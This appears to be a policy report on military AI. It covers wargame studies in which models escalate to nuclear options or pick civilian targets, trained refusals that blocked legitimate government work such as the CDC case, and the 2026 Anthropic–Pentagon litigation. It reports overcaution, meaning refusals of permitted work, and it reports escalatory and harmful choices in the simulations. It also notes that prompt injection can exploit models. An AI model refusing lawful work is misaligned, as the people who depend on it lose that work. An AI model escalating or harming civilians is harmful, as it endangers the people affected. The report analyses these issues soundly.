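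The finding that best applies to real advice is that the models answer inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times in 43% of cases, and in 24% its answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. Two aides could therefore bring the president opposite recommendations from the same model, even if they worded the question identically.

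Limiting models to a fixed list of moves causes a further distortion, because real advice can include conditions. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every option and write their own, which the models did in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics, the models wrote 40 alternatives. Most combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one had a nuclear element.

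The choice of referee also affects a game's results. Payne's software calculated the result of each move by fixed rules, but in Rivera's game a language model described the consequences. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees rule twice on the same 378 moves from another simulation, with the same dice rolls. The second ruling changed 14 to 16% of the outcomes when the referees could judge freely, compared with 3 to 6% when they could only adjust a result from a rulebook. Some of the unpredictable escalation in games with an AI referee may therefore come from the referee rather than the players.

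Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues tested no human players, so nobody knows how people would have acted in most of these games. Without that comparison, a model can be called aggressive only relative to another model or to what the researcher expected. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'.

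The historical record is a poor substitute for a human control group. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars credit a strong taboo. Payne raises the possibility that the world has been lucky, and that leaders under enough pressure would break the taboo. If so, the models might resemble people more than the record suggests. Jensen and colleagues recommend giving human experts the same questions as the models. Serving officers could also play Payne's game, and 21 games would take them a few weeks.

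Outside experts disagree about what the behaviour would mean in practice. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes Zhao, who suspects that models may not understand "stakes" as people perceive them. Johnson thinks AI could strengthen deterrence by making threats look more credible. Payne's games do not support Johnson's view, since opponents seldom backed down. But those opponents were also models, and a frightened human leader might react differently.

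### What governments have said about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The two missing from their list are Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons, and North Korea.

The best-known commitment came in November 2024, when the presidents of the two leading AI powers, Biden and Xi, met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and set up no inspections.

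Two years later, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement would be broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, but weaker because people can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Without a written text, the two governments could also give different accounts of what they agreed.

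Neither commitment covers advice. The president with ten minutes and three options has full control of the decision, which satisfies both commitments even if a model wrote every word on the page. Governments could close part of this gap by promising that people will draw up the first list of options in a nuclear crisis and that anything a model adds later will be labeled. A rival could not verify this promise from outside, but each government would still have a reason to keep it, because its own leader would otherwise be choosing from an incomplete list.

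## Refusals built into the models

When Touchent asked several language models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, some refused to answer. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because of how its developer trained it. The Pentagon sees refusals as a danger to troops who rely on the software, while its critics see them as one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer hands over a model.

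### Three kinds of limit

A developer can limit the use of a model through training, monitoring software or a contract. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank targets for a drone strike. If the developer trained the model to avoid such requests, it will refuse. Monitoring software is a separate program that checks the request or the answer and may block it. If the only limit is a contract, the model will rank the targets, and the officer may have broken the contract without having read it.

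The US District Court for the Northern District of California described all three in its August 2026 ruling. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had looser limits than commercial Claude.

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Part of the model | Part of the model, with fewer refusals of classified material |
| Monitoring software | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
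| Contract terms | Anthropic's general usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but a ban on the two red-line uses |

Of the three, only trained behaviour could make Claude Gov refuse a request. The red lines were contract terms, which do not change a model's answers.

A model's built-in refusals come from training rather than a list of forbidden words. The developer rewards some answers and penalises others, which adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Some of the resulting limits are specific. According to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that heard Anthropic's other case, the company has disabled Claude from performing tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Other limits come from broad principles in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy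 and political freedom. Broad principles can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but they also make the model's response to an unusual request harder to predict.

### What the developer can see and change

Because Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, it can't loosen the trained refusals for an urgent mission or tighten them after a scandal. The refusals can change only when the model is replaced. According to the district court, before approving a replacement, the testers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers.

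Anthropic also can't count refusals on these networks, because it can't see the prompts. It told the court that, outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. This is some evidence that refusals were rarely a serious problem. But an analyst who gets a refusal may reword the question or do the work by hand, and never report it.

Other suppliers may have more access than Anthropic. OpenAI says its agreement allows only cloud deployment, keeps its safety software running and keeps security-cleared employees involved. If so, OpenAI might notice and correct a pattern of refusals much sooner than Anthropic could. It would also have more of the continuing influence over a deployed system that the Pentagon wrongly said Anthropic had.

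### Ordinary questions that look dangerous

A model usually cannot verify who is making a request, so developers of consumer models train them to be careful with questions that a criminal might ask. Armed forces ask many such questions. For example, a bomb disposal technician may ask how a particular mine's fuze works, a medic how soon after exposure to a nerve agent the antidote stops helping, and a planner roughly how many casualties an attack on a bridge would cause.

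The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise enemy fighters for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Refusing is sensible when the user is a member of the public, but it makes the product useless to targeting staff doing lawful work.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when a commercial Claude model that its staff were using instead of Claude Gov refused some of their prompts. Tracking outbreaks requires asking about dangerous germs, so the CDC's legitimate work probably resembled the misuse that Anthropic tries to prevent. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners on a solution, and an email in the court record describes the issue as "almost resolved", though a military unit under attack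 could not wait for such a fix. The district court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

The size of the problem is hard to express in one number because a refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, depends heavily on which requests a tester includes. If 2% of a headquarters' prompts concern weapons, and a model refuses half of those but nothing else, its overall refusal rate is 1%. That seems harmless, but strike planners would find the model close to useless.

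A good test would report separate refusal rates for office work, medicine, intelligence and targeting, and have experts mark the requests that deserved a refusal. It would include several wordings of each request, because the models that refused Touchent's question took part when it was presented as a board game. It would also count evasive answers, because a planner who asks for a casualty estimate and gets a general lecture on the law of war loses as much time as one who is refused outright.

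### The clause in OpenAI's contract papers

The clearest evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals is in the contract papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. One of them, version "P00003", expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The definition gives no figure for "minimal", and the paper does not describe the requests that the models should accept.

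It is disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. On 6 February 2026 both sides signed a document indicating that the company accepted an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the signed version contained the clause. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

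OpenAI's spokesman said the company had rejected the wording in an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His statement fits the company's account, but it would also be true if a later contract had replaced one that contained the phrase. The agreement OpenAI signed for classified networks on 27 February has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

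Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, so there is little doubt about what the military wanted. Results from a refusal test would be more informative than the missing final contract, which would show what OpenAI promised but not how its model behaves. OpenAI could train a model that rarely refuses even if no clause required it.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean that the developer trained the model to recognise legitimate military work, so that it explains a mine fuze to a technician but still declines to design a nerve agent. A cruder way to lower the refusal rate would be to train the model to comply with everything. Both models would have very low refusal rates in normal use, because headquarters staff rarely ask for help with something like a nerve agent, and they would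 differ only in those rare cases, where refusal matters most.

### Danger to troops and unlawful orders

Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, warned in his March memorandum that Anthropic might make its software stop working or cause "some other disastrous action" that would endanger troops. Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, so the realistic risk is a refusal that the company trained into the model months earlier. For example, an officer at a base under rocket fire might ask a model to estimate the launch site from radar and sentry reports. If the model refuses because the answer would help kill the rocket crew, the next salvo may land before anyone has calculated the site by hand.

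The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. The institute is right, because a well-meant refusal delays the base as much as a malicious one.

When a model refuses a request, the officer using it at least knows immediately that he has no answer, and can turn to a colleague or another program. He has no such warning when the model gives a confident wrong answer, which may lead to shells hitting a village. A model that answers everything is therefore not necessarily safer for the troops who use it. Refusals are most dangerous where the military has cut the staff who could do the work without the model. Commanders can reduce the danger by keeping a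 backup, as they do for radios.

The argument for keeping some refusals is similar to the concern about drone swarms that always obey. American troops have a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order. If a commander tells ten analysts to list everyone who attended a funeral so that soldiers can kill them, any of the analysts can object or report him, but a commander with a model that never refuses can produce the list alone.

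The evidence that today's refusals provide such a check is weak. A model can judge whether an order is lawful only from the information it receives. Official records listed the Minab school as a military site, so even a very cautious model working from them would have had no reason to refuse. In Drinkall's simulated air wars, models sometimes chose civilian targets themselves. A refusal would help mainly when the wording of an order makes it obviously illegal, as with the funeral order, and a commander who knows this can reword the order.

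A model could also raise an objection without refusing. It could answer a question about a target, add that one of the files mentions a clinic next door, and send the warning to the unit's lawyer. The military would still make the decision, which would address much of the complaint that a private company is deciding which orders to carry out. But people can ignore a warning, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A tester who wants minimal refusals might also count the warning as a partial refusal and train the model not to give such warnings.

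Training a model never to refuse may have side effects too. The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so training on one kind of request can change how it handles others. If trainers reward a model for always naming a launch site, it might name one even when the reports are too vague, because "I can't tell from these reports" resembles a refusal. It might also become more likely to follow hostile instructions hidden in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. These effects may be small, and the Pentagon could find out by testing a model before and after such training. The tests should measure how often it refuses, how often it admits that it doesn't know, and how well it resists prompt injection.

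### How both courts can be right about the facts

The California district court ruled for Anthropic in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September under a different statute. Their accounts of the technology seem to conflict. The district court found that a delivered model is static and that Anthropic has no access to it. By then, the government had stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

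Both accounts can be true because they concern different times. Suppose Anthropic trains a model in January to be careful with questions about nerve agents and delivers it in March. In June, a medic asks about the antidote and the model refuses. The refusal results from the January training, even though Anthropic could not have intervened in June and may never hear about it.

In an April order, the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set the kill switch aside and raised another concern, that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). His later opinion held that the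 Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military will need newer versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training.

The courts disagree more about how much the facts prove. The district court attributed the CDC's trouble to its use of a commercial model not tailored to government work, while the D.C. Circuit saw the stopped tasks as support for the Pentagon's fears. The CDC incident shows that built-in limits can block legitimate government work, but it is poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat, because it involved a civilian agency and a model without the changes Anthropic made for national security users.

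The district court noted that the Pentagon decides when to deploy each model, and that the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a problem. Those tests should catch any refusal common enough to hamper daily work, but rare refusals are harder to find. If a model declines one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a test with 1,000 such requests has about a 10% chance of producing even one refusal.

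A restriction that a supplier deliberately hid would be even harder to detect. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery. The district court responded that many defence technology suppliers could do something similar, and found no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would.

In one episode, contract terms were confused with trained refusals. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to the D.C. Circuit, the dispute over whether the contract allowed this use left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. But a contract term cannot stop a deployed model from answering, so the uncertainty makes sense only for a later model, if Anthropic trained it to refuse what the contract forbids. According to the district court, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did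 not object to the use, and the government had identified no attempt to stop it.

Replacing Anthropic does not make models predictable. At the hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose reasoning people cannot fully inspect. Its lawyer in Washington said the main issue was trust and, according to Axios, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" removes the contractual red lines, but its next model may still refuse to answer the medic, so the Pentagon will have to test each new version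 for refusals.

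## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits

The Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use", and Anthropic insisted on its two red lines. Most of what the public knows about their talks comes from emails and sworn statements the two sides filed in court.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Until then, the department had no recorded concerns about Anthropic's restrictions on military use, and it had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. For the new platform, however, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous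 weapons.

From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract wording. Amodei wrote in January that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the company's models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help move the Pentagon to another supplier.

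Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The order came under a section heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It left Michael much less room to compromise with Anthropic.

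Mistrust then grew over a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation abroad. News reports linked the question to the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The papers filed in California do not make clear whether the executive was asking if Claude could do the task, if the use was legal or if it was right. Amodei said that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still listed the question among his reasons for considering Anthropic a risk.

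Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

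Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, considered these threats inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The Pentagon could reply that relying on an unreliable supplier is dangerous because the product is essential. That reply is reasonable if the Pentagon fears Anthropic will refuse to help, but weak if it fears sabotage, since forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software would increase the danger.

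Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no business working with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

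Taken literally, this last order reached far beyond the armed forces. A firm that made seats for Army helicopters and family cars would have had to give up either Claude or its Army work, even if only its car division used Claude, to answer customers' emails. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* noted at the time that there was no sign the Pentagon had formally put the designation into effect. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the boycott, but it never withdrew the post.

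Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System.

Michael finished the formal justification, a four-page risk memorandum, on 2 March, one business day after the announcement was posted. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role" in operations, became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioned the use of its technology. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

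The Pentagon's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month. That schedule put the end of the removal about four weeks past the deadline.

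The measures also put Anthropic's other business at risk. More than 100 corporate customers told the company they were worried about them. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. These were the company's own figures, but the government did not rebut them.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

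The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces and appoints the people who run them, and nobody elected Anthropic. The Pentagon adds a factual claim, that when troops depend on a model, the limits in its contract restrict what commanders can do with it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If that is right, a supplier of important military software has to accept every lawful use or give up the contract.

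Anthropic does not dispute where authority lies. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The argument is weakest where it treats a contractual limit as a veto, which would stop a decision from taking effect. If a company declines to sell its model for one purpose, the government can still pursue that purpose with another supplier's model, simpler software or people. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers. Anthropic also could not block a forbidden use on the Pentagon's networks, where its limits existed only in the contract.

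Michael's best evidence for a veto is his sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get permission for an exception to a red line. Under such a rule, if drones were approaching a ship and the captain wanted a model to choose which to shoot down, someone would first have to phone an Anthropic executive, which would give the company a part in a live operation.

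Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since the answer would otherwise always have been no. Lin found no evidence that the company sought any say over operations apart from the two restrictions. Still, the offer was a poor one, because the possibility of an exception would tempt the Navy to rely on a phone call. Under an absolute ban, the Navy would know in advance that it had to equip the ship with other software.

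A supplier's limit is closest to a veto when the customer has no substitute ready. Claude was already in use on classified networks in February, and replacing it took more than six months, so a refusal during that time could have hurt the Pentagon. Having several suppliers reduces such dependence, and by May the Pentagon had signed agreements with at least seven others. As Constantin noted, a presidential memorandum in June bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. This protects operations already under way without forcing a company to sell its model for every purpose.

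Those who argue that elected officials should set the limits also leave out Congress's role. Under an "any lawful use" term, the Pentagon must follow the prohibitions Congress has enacted, but it can decide for itself on uses Congress has not addressed, such as most purchases of Americans' data. That may be a reasonable default in an emergency, but it does not show that voters or their representatives have approved those uses.

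### Anthropic's case for declining a use

Anthropic accepts the Pentagon's authority over war but argues that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers the product unfit for, especially when it knows more than the customer about how the product fails. Similarly, a tyre maker can refuse to supply a racing team with tyres built for family cars, and the team will buy others. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so the Pentagon stood to lose one supplier and some time.

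This describes the red line on autonomous weapons fairly well, because Amodei opposed that use mainly over reliability. It fits the red line on surveillance much less well, because a better model would make that problem worse. Anthropic objects to surveillance because of gaps in the law and its view of how a democracy should treat its citizens. The company told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

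A developer's values are harder to defend than its knowledge of its product as a reason for limiting what a government does. Another developer might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally, or forbid surveillance of a political movement it likes. People who welcomed Anthropic's refusal would probably object to those limits. If all the leading developers adopted the same restriction, the government would have no alternative supplier, and a few companies would in effect have set national policy.

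Anthropic can answer that a right to decline business does not depend on having a good reason. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepted much of this, writing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objected that a supplier cannot keep control over lawful military uses once the mission depends on its technology.

Both arguments depend heavily on how easily the Pentagon can replace a supplier. When several comparable models are for sale, a refusal hinders the military little and looks much more like an ordinary business decision than a veto. If only one company had a model good enough for missile defence, its refusal would in effect be a veto, and the case for using the Defense Production Act would be strong. In 2026 the Pentagon found replacements, although one official who used Claude at home complained that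 the government's tools were far slower.

Neither argument explains why the government needed to do more than end the contract. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the department had invoked a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The courts had to decide whether it was allowed to do that.

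### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they give him different powers. The company challenged both designations on 9 March. It filed one case in Lin's court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, because only that court can review designations under the newer statute.

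| | Section 3252 (California case) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Washington case) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the Pentagon may bar | Supplies for national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
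| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the company did not fit the definition in Section 3252 because the law concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

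Lin also found that the department had not followed the required steps. Hegseth had to determine that no milder measure would do, but the record contains no evidence that anyone considered one. The Pentagon's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext and that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a reasoned basis. But she rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

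The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. In September, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating further use of Claude as a risk that the 2018 law covers. They relied on Claude's trained refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation.

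The words "any person" explain part of the disagreement, because they meant that under the 2018 law the Pentagon did not have to show that an American company was an adversary. But the statute still requires a risk that this person will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. When a model refuses to answer the medic's question about a nerve agent, its developer has manipulated the model's function in a broad sense. In a narrower sense, if the developer announced the limit beforehand, it has sold a product with a known limitation, like a van with a speed limiter.

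Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the statute more narrowly in her dissent and concluded that it did not authorise the action against Anthropic, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Constantin reports that she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, and that she found its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to other threats.

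The narrower reading seems more convincing. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and no developer can guarantee how a model will respond to an unusual one. If that is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any AI supplier it has a dispute with. The majority's best answer is that the law still requires an official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is available. But this requirement offers little protection if judges accept the official's findings without examining them.

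The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute before the September ruling, Calvert (2026) criticized officials for making flimsy allegations of security threats and attacking companies on social media.

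### Punishment for speech or for refusing a contract?

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's First Amendment claim. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Both courts accepted the first two, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic's advocacy caused the government's action, and the difference between the statutes is not the main reason.

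Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. In the passages that Reason reproduces, Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual." He acknowledged that Hegseth's post complained of "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", but thought such rhetoric was a poor guide to whether an official's decision is lawful.

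Lin noted that the restrictions had existed for two years without causing alarm. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown, but two days later he was still close to a deal. The government had also told her court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would therefore not have removed the supposed danger, so it is harder to believe that refusing them was the whole cause. The district court concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

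Timing alone cannot show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth had already threatened the designation on 24 February and tied it to the contract term, so a refusal sent privately might well have led to the same designation. That supports Katsas. But a private refusal seems much less likely to have led the housing finance regulator to drop Claude, or Hegseth to announce a boycott he had no power to impose, so those measures look like punishment for the public criticism.

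The two conclusions can both be partly right because the courts reviewed different actions. The Washington court examined only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin also considered the president's order and the boycott.

The courts also differed on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to defend itself. Lin held that the government should have heard the company before acting, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it could reach into deployed models. The Washington majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 law permits the government to act before hearing the company only when an urgent security interest requires it. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which does not suggest urgency. It may have needed that time to replace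 the model during wartime, but that does not explain why it couldn't give Anthropic a few days to respond.

### What the rulings leave in force

After both rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The seat maker may keep using Claude in its car division. Civilian agencies cannot use the president's order as grounds for banning Anthropic's products, but they may still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons. The government was expected to fight the August ruling, according to Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

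On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues in the petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full courts grant few such requests.

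A win would remove the label and reassure Anthropic's other customers, but it would not return Claude to the Pentagon's networks, because no court has said the department must buy it.

### Congress and the limits of a contract

Neither court had to decide whether the military should let a language model select targets or profile Americans. Congress could decide both questions, but its response has been modest. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent the committees six identical letters that did not explain this, and according to Lin, Congress did not ask for more.

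Legislators have shown more interest in the uses themselves, through the Senate panel's rules on autonomous weapons and the bills on data purchases. The annual defence authorisation act would be a natural place for either kind of limit, because Congress passes one nearly every year. It enacted Section 3252 as part of the act for 2011.

A contract can set limits faster than legislation can. Anthropic's two restrictions applied from the start of its work with the Pentagon, while the 2024 bill on data purchases stalled in the Senate. A developer can also revise its terms with each new model, using test results that legislators will not see.

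A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the Pentagon could escape Anthropic's red lines by changing suppliers. The limits were also hard to enforce because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. Congress has much better enforcement tools than a supplier. Its committees can demand records and question officials under oath, and Congress can withhold money from a programme that breaks the rules. These powers do not guarantee compliance, since agencies have interpreted surveillance laws in secret before.

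Legal limits on military AI are also missing in places that regulate AI more strictly. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

The surveillance limit belongs in a statute because it concerns the rights of citizens, who are not parties to the contract and usually cannot find out if officials break it. A warrant requirement for data the government buys would also still apply as models change.

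A limit based on reliability is harder to write into law. If Congress banned language models from selecting targets because the models of 2026 make too many mistakes, the ban might be out of date in two years. It might also rule out a system that protects a ship from missiles better than its crew could. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to test each model against a realistic enemy before the model may select a target, name the official who accepts the results, and report every waiver to the armed services committees within, say, 30 days. Directive 3000.09 already contains some of these requirements, but the Pentagon issued it and can rewrite it without asking Congress.

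## What other developers allow and refuse

Anthropic's red lines stopped applying on the Pentagon's classified networks when Claude was removed, so the terms for its replacements now matter more. A War Department release of 1 May 2026 named eight companies that would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on those networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some of the contract wording is publicly known for only OpenAI and Google.

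### OpenAI's rules since 2024

OpenAI once banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* reports that the company dropped the ban in January 2024 to allow discussions about cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the ban. In the entry for 10 January 2024, the company says only that the new policies are clearer and give more guidance for particular services.

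The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. It forbids using the company's services to develop, buy or use weapons, or for national security work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. But OpenAI can grant exceptions to individual partners. The Pentagon's permitted uses therefore depend on its contract and on principles for national security work that OpenAI published in July 2026.

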